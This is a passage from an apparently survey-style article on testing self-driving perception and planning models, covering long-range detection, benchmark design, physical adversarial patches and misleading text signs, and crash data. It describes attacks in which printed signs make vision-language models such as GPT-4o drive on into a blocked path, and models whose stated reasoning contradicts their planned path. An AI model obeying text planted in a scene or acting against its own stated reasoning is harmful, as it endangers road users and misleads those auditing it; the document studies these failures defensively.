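The camera detector was the best of the three at short range but almost useless beyond 150 metres. The other two had low scores at short range and kept about 70% of them at that distance.

The models had trained on TruckDrive, so unfamiliar data cannot be the main explanation here. One cause is low resolution. In a TruckDrive camera with a 53-degree view, a person half a metre wide spans about ten pixels at 200 metres. Ghilotti and colleagues had to shrink the images threefold to run the camera models within computing limits, which reduced that width to about three pixels. Depth is also hard to estimate from cameras at this range. The best method that compares two camera views was off by an average of about 20 metres at distances of 150 to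 250 metres.

Many models also convert the scene into a grid seen from above. If the grid covers a larger area with the same number of cells, each cell is bigger. In the end-to-end model that Ghilotti and colleagues trained, a cell was 1.25 metres wide, so small debris or lost cargo could disappear within it. More highway data alone will not remove these limits. Detectors that work on flat images did better, and the best reached 43.2% at 150 to 250 metres but only 15.3% farther out.

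### Vision-language models that answer without an image

Vision-language models may cope better with bad weather than ordinary driving models because they have trained on far more varied images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They asked 12 models about clear images, 15 kinds of corrupted image, and completely black images.

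Corruption made little difference to most of the models, while people's scores fell by about a fifth. This looked like robustness until the researchers compared the answers with those for black images. On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, where random guessing would score about 33%, the results were:

| | Clear image | No image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
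| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Humans | 93.3% | not tested |

GPT-4o did no better with the image than without it, even though the researchers had chosen the data to favour scenes it could interpret. Without the image, it kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions. With the images blacked out, it still gave plausible descriptions of what other road users would do.

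A model can guess some answers from the wording of the questions. Many questions named a camera and the object's position in its image, which are clues to how a vehicle there is likely to be moving. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took their questions, "going straight" was also the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behaviour, so a program that always gave this answer would get that score without using the images. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but the clues in the wording remained.

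Testing with black images shows differences between models that the ordinary score does not. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL are almost equally accurate on clear images, but only Qwen2-VL's accuracy drops sharply when black images replace them. The difference between a model's two scores does not measure exactly how much it uses the image. Qwen2-VL fell below chance, perhaps because it sometimes declined to answer, and GPT-4o may have answered different questions correctly in the two conditions. The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for 2026 models, but the same check works on any newer model.

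The scoring can also discourage a model from saying that an image is unreadable, because a multiple-choice test marks that answer as wrong even when it is correct. When the question mentioned the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for dark images and 9 for foggy ones. Xie and colleagues found that the models' answers became more uncertain, and some stated that the image did not allow a conclusion.

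The WildDash 2 benchmark has 776 frames, of which 144 are negative test images. These include blank frames, drone footage, abstract paintings of driving scenes and an indoor volleyball match. A model earns credit for correctly outlining anything recognisable, such as a person, and for marking the rest as invalid. A model trained on Mapillary Vistas scored 17.1% on these images, and further training raised its score to 21.1%.

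Multiple-choice tests could use a similar rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "cannot tell" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p scores p − c(1 − p) on average by guessing, which is better than answering "cannot tell" only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Guessing always helps when there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 9 points it helps only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. That threshold is closer to the certainty a car needs before it treats a dark road as empty.

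## Tests with objects made to deceive the model

Fog and lost furniture occur by chance, so a developer can weigh how badly a model handles them against how rarely they appear. Rarity doesn't protect a model against someone who builds an object to deceive it. In the risk sum Σ fᵢqᵢ, the natural frequency f of any particular printed pattern is practically zero, but once an attacker puts one up at a busy junction, every passing car encounters it. If 200 driverless cars with the same software pass each day and the pattern fools 1% of them, that junction produces about two failures a day. Millions of miles without a failure offer little reassurance, because the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for the mix of scenes that the fleet has driven through.

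### What an attacker knows and can do

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to an image will affect the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the results. Keeping a model secret does not fully protect it, because different models share weaknesses, as they did on natural adversarial examples. An attacker can therefore compute a pattern on one model and use it on another. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patterns computed for one family of end-to-end driving models also steered two other models on all four test routes, though not on every attempt. In a physical test, changing the pattern on a screen in front of a vehicle's camera changed how the vehicle steered.

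*AD²* (2026) groups attacks by method. Digital attacks change the image data directly, physical attacks change or add objects in the environment, and physics-based attacks exploit the hardware, for example by using sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Physical attacks matter most here because they require no access to the car's computers.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

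The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max over δ in Δ of E_{t∼T} [ L( f( t(x, δ) ), y ) ]

Here x is the scene and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as any pattern that fits on a poster. Each t is one viewing condition, a combination of distance, angle and light, and T is the range of conditions the attacker expects. The model f turns the resulting image into an output, and the loss L grows as that output gets further from the correct output y. E is the average over viewing conditions.

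The average over views is needed because a car moves. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that the printed patterns of the time seemed to work only from a narrow range of distances, so an approaching car would soon recognise the object correctly. They argued that such attacks might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues described a way to do this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by optimising a pattern over many views at once.

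In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) compared signs optimised for a single picture with signs optimised over many. The signs carried misleading text for a drone that was choosing a rooftop to land on. Those tailored to a single picture worked 84% of the time on that picture, but 48% of the time on new pictures. Those optimised over many pictures worked 73% of the time, and 71% of the time on new pictures.

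A pattern optimised over many views still works better in some than in others. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested posters on the road surface against camera models that locate objects in three dimensions. The posters worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Nearer the car, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and farther away the poster fills too little of the image. Patterns also lose some of their effect outside the simulator. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, less than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the test site.

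### From a missed stop sign to a missed stop

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put patches on stop signs and showed that vision models misread or missed them. Their attack on a detector succeeded about 63.5% of the time within 30 feet (nine metres). Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the attack in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) and succeeded 61.0% of the time. They then asked whether it would make a car run the stop sign.

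Researchers printed full-size copies of signs from three published attacks, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found them. They then simulated a car that failed to detect its stop sign at the same rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and speed control from openpilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma.ai. It never ran the stop sign in 150 runs at 25 to 35 mph, covering five combinations of attack and detector, although the strongest attack had a success rate of 71.2% when judged on the detector alone.

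The detection rates at each distance explain much of this gap. For that strongest attack they were:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% attack success rate is the detector's average miss rate over nine distance ranges. Five of those ranges were beyond 20 metres, where the detector also missed the unaltered sign. The average miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated the same way, was 66.4%. The patch made a large difference only in the last metre of the test, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the sign with the patch slightly more often than the unaltered one.

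The attack on another detector, which was better at long range, also failed near the stopping distance. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

Even with no violations in thirty runs per combination, the true rate could be as high as 10%, by the 3/n rule. The simulation also dropped detections at random from frame to frame, whereas on a real road an awkward angle may cause a long run of misses. Most importantly, Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the design of the attacks. Earlier attackers had optimised over sign sizes that did not match what a camera records on the approach to a junction, so they had used the wrong T in the formula. Redesigned attacks raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. The original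 result is therefore good evidence that published success rates had been misleading, but it gives little reason to think that cars are safe from a better-informed attacker.

In *SecureNN*, Lin and Chen (2021) summarise an attack that used a 3D-printed object against industry-grade driving software. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time and had a 100% crash rate in end-to-end tests.

Measuring distance gives a car a second source of information besides object recognition, but attackers can target that too. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make camera systems misjudge how far away an obstacle is. To estimate distance, such systems often compare where the same point appears in two cameras, and several points in a repeated pattern can match equally well. Burbano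 and colleagues mention attacks that insert false points into a lidar's data. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a recent attack on both lidar and cameras, but the attacker has to stick tape over the sensor.

### Tests on commercial sign recognition

Tests on products are more informative than tests on research models because a product includes any processing its manufacturer has added around the model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers designed altered speed-limit signs without access to the system's internals, and the signs consistently fooled the system in a real car under real driving conditions.

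That result turned out to be atypical. In work presented at a security conference in 2025, researchers tried published attacks on a range of commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions of certain systems but not against the rest, and the overall success rate was much lower than the laboratory results had suggested.

The researchers think a major reason may be a memory feature common in these products. Once the system has recognised a sign, it stores the sign and its location and keeps the sign active even if it leaves the camera's view. This is useful in ordinary driving, because a van can block the view of a sign and a speed limit still applies after the car has passed the sign. It also means that an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent the system from recognising it even once, while a fake sign may need to work only once.

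A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the camera has a usable view of the sign in n frames, the attack succeeds in each with probability s, the frames are independent, and one recognition is enough to store a sign. The chance that the attack succeeds against the whole system is then

hiding a real sign: sⁿ

creating a fake sign: 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If frames were independent, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames would have only a 12% chance of hiding it for 20 frames in a row. A fake sign that the system accepts in just 10% of frames would have an 88% chance of entering its memory over the same 20 frames, if one recognition were enough to store it. These percentages are only illustrative, because neighbouring frames are far from independent and real systems may require several recognitions. Still, a per-frame success rate can greatly overstate the danger of a hidden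 stop sign and understate that of a fake one. The researchers designed new measures of success that account for the memory, and when they used them to reassess the published attacks, some of the results contradicted earlier claims.

The memory does not protect against an altered sign that the system misreads in every usable frame, which may be how some attacks succeeded reliably. Light can also change a sign without anyone touching it. *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) points to a survey whose examples include using a flashlight to make a 30 km/h sign read as 80.

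Lane keeping may be more vulnerable to attack than sign recognition. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time, so a supervising driver would be a weak backup against such an attack. A car at 30 mph has over a second to detect a stop sign as it closes from 30 to 15 metres away, but a lane-centring system steers by its current estimate of the lane, so an error can move the car almost at once.

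Developers can defend a model by training it on attacked images or by cleaning up images before the model processes them. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested these and other defences on openpilot and on YOLO, a widely used detector, and found that they had limitations against complex attacks.

### Written text in the scene

A vision-language model can read text in an image, which gives an attacker another way to deceive it. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues first described the problem in CLIP, which would classify an object as whatever was handwritten on a label stuck to it. Later work traced the error to parts of the network that pass information about text into its final description of the image.

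Burbano and colleagues applied the idea to driving. They optimised the wording and appearance of signs, then tested them on DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about a road scene before choosing an action. On images not used to design the signs, DriveLM running on GPT-4o chose the action the attacker wanted 81.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, an open model, the sign raised the rate by only about 18 points, from 33.1% to 51.3%.

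They also printed signs meant to make a small robotic car keep going when another robot blocked its way and the correct command was to stop.

| | No sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The researchers removed the sign in the condition without an attack, so a blank or neutral sign would have been a stronger control. However, the wording clearly mattered, because in a separate DriveLM test with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% when the researchers optimised a sign's appearance but not its words.

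Drivers need to read signs about closures and diversions, so telling the model to ignore all text would not solve the problem. In an edited street scene from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard displayed the words "turn right". In another edited scene, it drove past a real "Road Closed" sign. These are single cases, but they show that a model can obey irrelevant text and also fail to follow a real sign.

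Text may also cause harm without changing the model's decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a model reason for longer. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 14 metres for each second its response is delayed.

None of these tests demonstrates a weakness in cars now on sale. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* points out that Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models, whereas production cars often use more specialised systems. A model trained for driving may be less likely to follow misleading text. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that plain malicious prompts barely changed the planned path of Alpamayo 1.5, although the researchers typed them into the model's text input instead of putting them in the scene. The concern still extends beyond research systems, because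 Waymo's cars also use a vision-language model. Tests on GPT-4o cannot show how well that model and Waymo's separate path check would resist a misleading sign.

### Datasets of physical attacks

Research groups have usually tested their own patches in their own car parks, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *APRICOT* (2019) standardises the photographs, with more than 1,000 annotated pictures of printed patches in public places, taken from various distances and angles and in different light. The patches target three detectors. The researchers also found that software could flag the patches effectively, even when it looked only for anomalies and had not been trained on attacks.

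A new detector may do well on fixed photographs simply because nobody designed a patch against it. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) instead lets researchers insert any patch into real street pictures containing more than 14,000 traffic signs. The software adjusts each patch to the light and to the sign's position and angle. Researchers can therefore test new attacks under the same conditions, although the patches are computed rather than printed.

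*Not What You Asked For* describes SCAM as the largest collection of real-world attacks that use written text. The misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *MetAdv* (2025) tests the rest of the driving system with ten physical attacks in a closed-loop simulator, which can also send its commands to real vehicles.

A good score on a fixed collection shows only that the model resists the attacks in it. An attacker who knows about a defence can optimise new attacks against it, so a fair test has to include such attacks.

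### Whether attacks are a practical road risk

Sceptics can cite the weak results on commercial products and the car's other safeguards. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, argues that a self-driving car will still detect cross traffic and brake if it misses an obscured stop sign. An attacker also has simpler options, such as removing the stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) calls the academic findings "theoretical security concerns" and contrasts them with the real accidents that led the robotaxi company Cruise to stop operating.

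Attacks remain a concern because these safeguards cover some better than others. Detecting cross traffic does not help a car that brakes in front of a lorry because of a fake sign, or one that leaves its lane. Ismail considers written signs more alarming because they can make a model disregard a danger it has already recognised. The redesigned stop-sign attacks also show that an attack can fail because its designers made a mistake that can be corrected. On present evidence, ordinary perception failures look like the larger risk on the road, but weak results from old attacks do not justify leaving deliberate attacks out of testing.

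No public investigation appears to have attributed a road crash to an attack of this kind. That is some evidence that such attacks are rare, though investigators could overlook one. Burbano and colleagues note that an attacker could show a message on a removable display and delete it afterwards, in which case the car's camera recordings might be the only evidence.

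## Tests of whole driving systems in rare situations

Most of the tests so far scored what a model detects in an image. Such scores can predict driving performance poorly, as the stop-sign experiments showed. Average precision, for example, penalises a missed parked car far off the path as much as a missed child directly ahead.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Researchers can use a planner to weight detection errors by how much they affect the car's plan. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) ran a planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured how much its plan changed. They trained the planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It divides the ground around the car into 30-centimetre squares and estimates how likely the car is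 to be in each square at quarter-second intervals over the next four seconds or so.

Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the difference at each time step:

PKL = Σ D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the probability of square x when the planner works from the true objects, and Q(x) is the probability when it works from the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

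In an invented example, there is one time step and two squares. The car reaches one by braking and the other by driving on.

| Missed object | Chance of braking, true objects | Chance of braking, detected objects | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child ahead | 90% | 10% | 1.76 |
| Parked car far off the path | 5% | 4% | 0.001 |

For the child, the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. Missing the child therefore gives a sum more than a thousand times as large as missing the parked car does.

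Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from real scenes. PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while nuScenes' own detection score hardly changed. They also took scenes on which the two measures disagreed, showed online workers two sets of errors in each, and asked which set was more dangerous. PKL matched 79% of the 730 answers. However, some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured intuitions about danger rather than crashes.

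Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, scored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge with PKL and found only some correlation with average precision. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) argues that PKL may change drastically with a different planner and that its values are hard to interpret.

PKL's dependence on its planner is a bigger problem in rare situations. The planner learned from ordinary traffic in Boston and Singapore. If it barely reacts to a mattress in the lane, a detector that misses the mattress scores almost the same as one that finds it. PKL also needs a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end model may not produce.

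### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers can test end-to-end models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they give the model recorded sensor data and compare the path it plans with the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, in a simulator or on a road, so its output affects what the car's cameras record next.

Open-loop tests take little compute and use real images, but they miss errors that build up as a model drives. Suppose a model drifts ten centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test, each frame comes from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so the error one second ahead is always ten centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off after ten seconds unless the model corrects itself, and it may then be in a position that never occurred in the training data.

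A closed-loop average can still hide where a model fails. In tests of leading models, *LaWanle* (2026) found 1.4 to 7.4 times as many failures per kilometre in turns as on straight road. Straight road made up 80% to 94% of the distance.

The usual open-loop score is the average distance between the model's path and the recorded one, so a safe path that differs from the recorded one still counts as an error. If debris lies in the lane and the human driver passed two metres to its left, a model that passes two metres to its right is four metres off. A model that drives straight into the debris is only two metres off, so it gets the better score.

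Models that ignore the scene can also score well on distance. Xu and colleagues cite two studies in which extrapolating the car's past motion, without any camera images, did well on nuScenes. This works because most recorded driving is predictable. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes. A good distance score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its cameras.

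### Rated paths in WOD-E2E

Xu and colleagues designed WOD-E2E, the collection of rare scenes that Waymo mined from its logs, to avoid both problems. Its 4,021 segments each last 20 seconds and include video from eight cameras. Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of the test segments. The segments cover 11 scenario types, including intersections, cyclists and a category of hand-picked difficult cases. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page shows examples such as a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph.

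The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's path with three paths that people have graded:

1. A labeller watches the segment and marks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the problem is apparent.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths. Software reduces them to a varied handful, and the raters choose three, at least one of which must be good driving.
3. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for driving that is unsafe, illegal or too slow to react, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.
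4. Software compares the model's path with each rated path at 3 and 5 seconds. At about 40 km/h or more, it may be off by 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, and by 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. These tolerances shrink with speed, down to half.
5. Within the tolerances, the model earns the rated path's full score s. Outside them, it earns s × 0.1^(r − 1), where r is the error divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction that ratio is larger.
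6. The software keeps the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results for the two times, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

Suppose the raters gave 10 points to a path that swerves around debris, and the model's path is 0.8 metres to the side of that path at 3 seconds and 2.7 metres at 5 seconds. The first error is within the tolerance, so it scores 10. The second is 1.5 times the tolerance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If neither of the other rated paths is a better match, the model's score is the average of the two, 6.6.

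Among the methods that Xu and colleagues described in their 2025 results, a vision-language model called Poutine scored highest, at 7.986. UniPlan followed with 7.779 and HMVLM with 7.736. Swin-Trajectory, a small network that uses only three front cameras and no language model, still reached 7.543. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, so newer entries may have scored higher.

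The rater score distinguished good driving from closeness to the recorded path. Across 19 entries, it correlated only mildly with average distance from that path. WayNet, one of the closest entries, had a much lower rater score than most of the others.

However, the floor of 4 makes the average score a poor measure of safety. A model that earns 10 in 80% of scenes and 4 in the other 20%, where it drives into the obstacle, averages 8.8, while a model that earns a safe 8 in every scene averages 8. Poutine's developers also used the score as the training reward, so its lead may partly reflect skill at matching rated paths. The test is also open-loop, so a model's steering does not affect what it encounters next.

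### Plans that contradict the stated reasoning

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they output a path, and the path can contradict the reasoning. For example, a model might write that it will slow down and steer left because the right side of its lane is closed, then output a path that goes straight on at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues built KITScenes LongTail to measure how often this happens. Its 1,000 nine-second scenarios, recorded in and around Karlsruhe and elsewhere in south-west Germany, include road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

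The software extracts four actions from the text: the steering and acceleration for the first three seconds of the plan, and the steering and acceleration for the last two. It then compares these actions with the planned path. A separate planning score depends on the kind of driving the path most resembles: up to 10 points for the expert's path, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for ignoring the route instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash.

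The researchers then used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the actions stated in the text into a path, and scored that path too. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Scenarios in which all four actions match | Score of the model's own path | Score of the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
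| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Requiring all four actions to match is a strict criterion. OneVL, another driving model, matched 77% of individual actions but all four in only 39% of scenarios. Still, the mismatch is too common for a few borderline cases to explain, and it persisted when the general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

For eight of the ten models, the stated actions made a better plan than the model's own path. The exceptions were the two best planners, Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5. Removing Alpamayo 2's reasoning left its planning score almost unchanged, at 5.10, and its paths stayed largely sensible even when the researchers made the reasoning text nonsensical.

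Wagner and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is more useful for auditing a model than people assume, because it usually describes a better plan. This is doubtful for failure investigations, which need to explain why the car took its path. These experiments suggest that the text often had little to do with the path.

Their planning score is also open-loop, but they checked it against closed-loop results in simulation. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for distance from the recorded path, where a good measure would be close to −1. The new score therefore accounts for only about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results (the square of the correlation), and distance for about 20%.

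### Changing one thing on a route

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving systems in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, on 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road, traffic and destination but one targeted change. The 17 kinds of changed scenario include ones where animals replace the pedestrians, a construction site has no warning sign, or trucks block the whole road. Many of the unusual objects are directly in the car's way, whereas StreetHazards mostly placed its strange objects where they didn't matter to the driver.

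| Model | Success on ordinary routes | Success on changed routes | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 |

The seven learned models' average success rate fell 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is the average relative loss. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formula as 100 × (changed − ordinary) / ordinary. The rule-based expert, which receives perfect information about the scene and which the researchers had extended to handle the new scenarios, succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

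PlanT 2.0 also receives the true positions of all objects, so none of its drop in score comes from perception errors, yet its score fell more than any other model's. When the researchers removed the cones from construction sites but left the large warning sign, its combined score for success and driving quality fell from 100 to 0. The score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign instead. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a familiar marker, but not to avoid whatever blocked the lane.

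On fully blocked roads, TransFuser++ sometimes detected the vehicle ahead correctly but still planned to drive on at full speed. When cars were parked at odd angles, it often estimated the angle wrong but sometimes got past them anyway. A score based only on perception would have missed the planning failure on blocked roads and penalised the angle errors even when the system got past the parked cars.

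The worst results came from tests with a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. The four strongest models' scores all fell from around 100 to 0, even that of TransFuser++, whose lidar should have measured a solid surface. SimLingo, a vision-language model, also hit pedestrians walking along its lane in 87% of cases, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

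The models handled other changes better. Their scores stayed high when the added objects were irrelevant, although some models reacted to them. When a construction site was in the next lane, SimLingo slowed down and PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were directly ahead. Three of the four strongest models still obeyed stop signs whose textures had been altered, for example with snow or stickers. The models were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles, probably because long-legged animals look more like pedestrians.

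Later systems do better. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a model on situations just before an expert had to take over from it. The model succeeded on the changed routes about 11 percentage points more often than SimLingo, and stopped at blocked roads although its training contained no such scenario. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) lists a system based on the BridgeDrive model that succeeded on 95% of the ordinary routes and 75% of the changed ones, and another that succeeded on 99% and 94%. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its scenarios, but its code and routes are public, so developers can still learn which situations to prepare for.

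### Adding hazards to real photographs

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) made their pairs from real images. They took 850 nuScenes scenes and used image-editing software to insert hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind something or a collapsed road surface. They defined 21 kinds of hazard and conflict, and a vision-language model chose scenes where each would be plausible. After automated quality checks, 3,181 pairs remained. People inspected 168 of these and approved 163.

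The human driver's recorded path is no use as a reference here, because it may run straight through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead marked a region on the ground that the car must not enter. The unsafe rate is the share of planned paths that enter it. A second measure also takes the required safety margin into account:

clearance score = 0 if the path enters the region, and otherwise the smaller of d/d_safe and 1

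Here d is the smallest distance between the car and the region, and d_safe is the required margin. If the margin is two metres and the car would pass one metre away, the score is 0.5. Stopping, yielding and driving around the hazard can all earn the full score.

All seven planners entered the region in most cases. The best, ST-P3, did so in 78.1% of cases and had a mean clearance score of 21.0%, while the worst, DrivoR, did so in 92.1%. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most in response to the hazard, by 2.2 metres on average, but still had an unsafe rate of 78.9%.

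The test is open-loop, so these figures are not crash rates. A car that plans to drive through a hazard in one frame may brake in the next. The planners also received the history from the original scene, where the driver had nothing to avoid, and this may have made them more likely to carry on. Inserted objects can also look slightly wrong, as in the Fishyscapes photographs, although the small manual check suggests that obvious faults were rare.

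Luo and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to choose among five strategies, such as stopping or yielding. It chose an acceptable one in 51.9% of cases. When a second model first described the hazard to it from the same images, the share rose to 70.7%. The hazards were evidently visible in many of the images where the first model had chosen badly.

### What a pair can isolate

In collected footage, a rare feature usually appears with others, as rain probably does with darkness in WildDash 2. A pair of scenes that differ in only one feature isolates its effect. If a model drives safely past a construction site with cones but hits it when they are removed, the missing cones caused the collision. The researchers can then put the cones back and remove the sign to test whether the model also relies on the sign.

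Comparing paired routes also shows whether a model failed because of the rare feature or would have failed anyway. SimLingo failed on 45.0% of the changed routes and 20.7% of the ordinary ones, so the changes raised its failure rate by only about 24 percentage points.

Researchers can also test situations that would be too dangerous to stage and that a fleet might take years to record, such as people walking in front of a car that fails to slow down. However, like other stress tests, pairs do not measure how often such situations arise, and they cover only the changes that researchers have thought of.

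### From simulation to the road

None of these benchmarks compares a model's failures in simulation with its failures on real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. It may not even be necessary, since a model trained on real video could fail in CARLA only because the graphics look artificial.

Success rates are the results least likely to carry over from simulation to real roads. CARLA has only a few designs of construction site, so a model can handle them by recognising one warning sign. A model trained on thousands of real sites is less able to rely on a single cue. Simulation can also exaggerate a danger. The adversarial camouflage described earlier worked less well on a physical model car than in simulation.

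The general failure, responding to a familiar cue and ignoring an unfamiliar obstacle, is more likely to occur on real roads. *Fail2Drive* found it in closed loop with artificial images, and *ExceptionDrive* found similar behaviour in open loop with real photographs. The two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. But both tested research models, so neither result applies directly to a commercial car with several kinds of sensor and a separate check on its planned path.

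A more direct test would put soft obstacles on a closed track, reproduce the same scenes in a simulator, and run the same model in both. If the model failed in 40 of 100 simulated scenes and 30 of the matching track runs, with 24 failures in common, the simulator would have predicted 80% of the track failures, and 60% of its predicted failures would have been real. The false predictions would take engineers time to investigate, but a team that relied on the simulator alone would not find the six failures it missed before the car was on the road.

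## Crash statistics, investigations and recalls

Once driving systems operate in public traffic, their crashes and traffic violations also provide evidence of their failures. In the United States, this evidence comes from crash reports that companies must file, the companies' own statistics, and defect investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. These sources seem to conflict for Waymo, whose cars crash far less often than human drivers do but keep making mistakes that most learner drivers would avoid.

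### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison for its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

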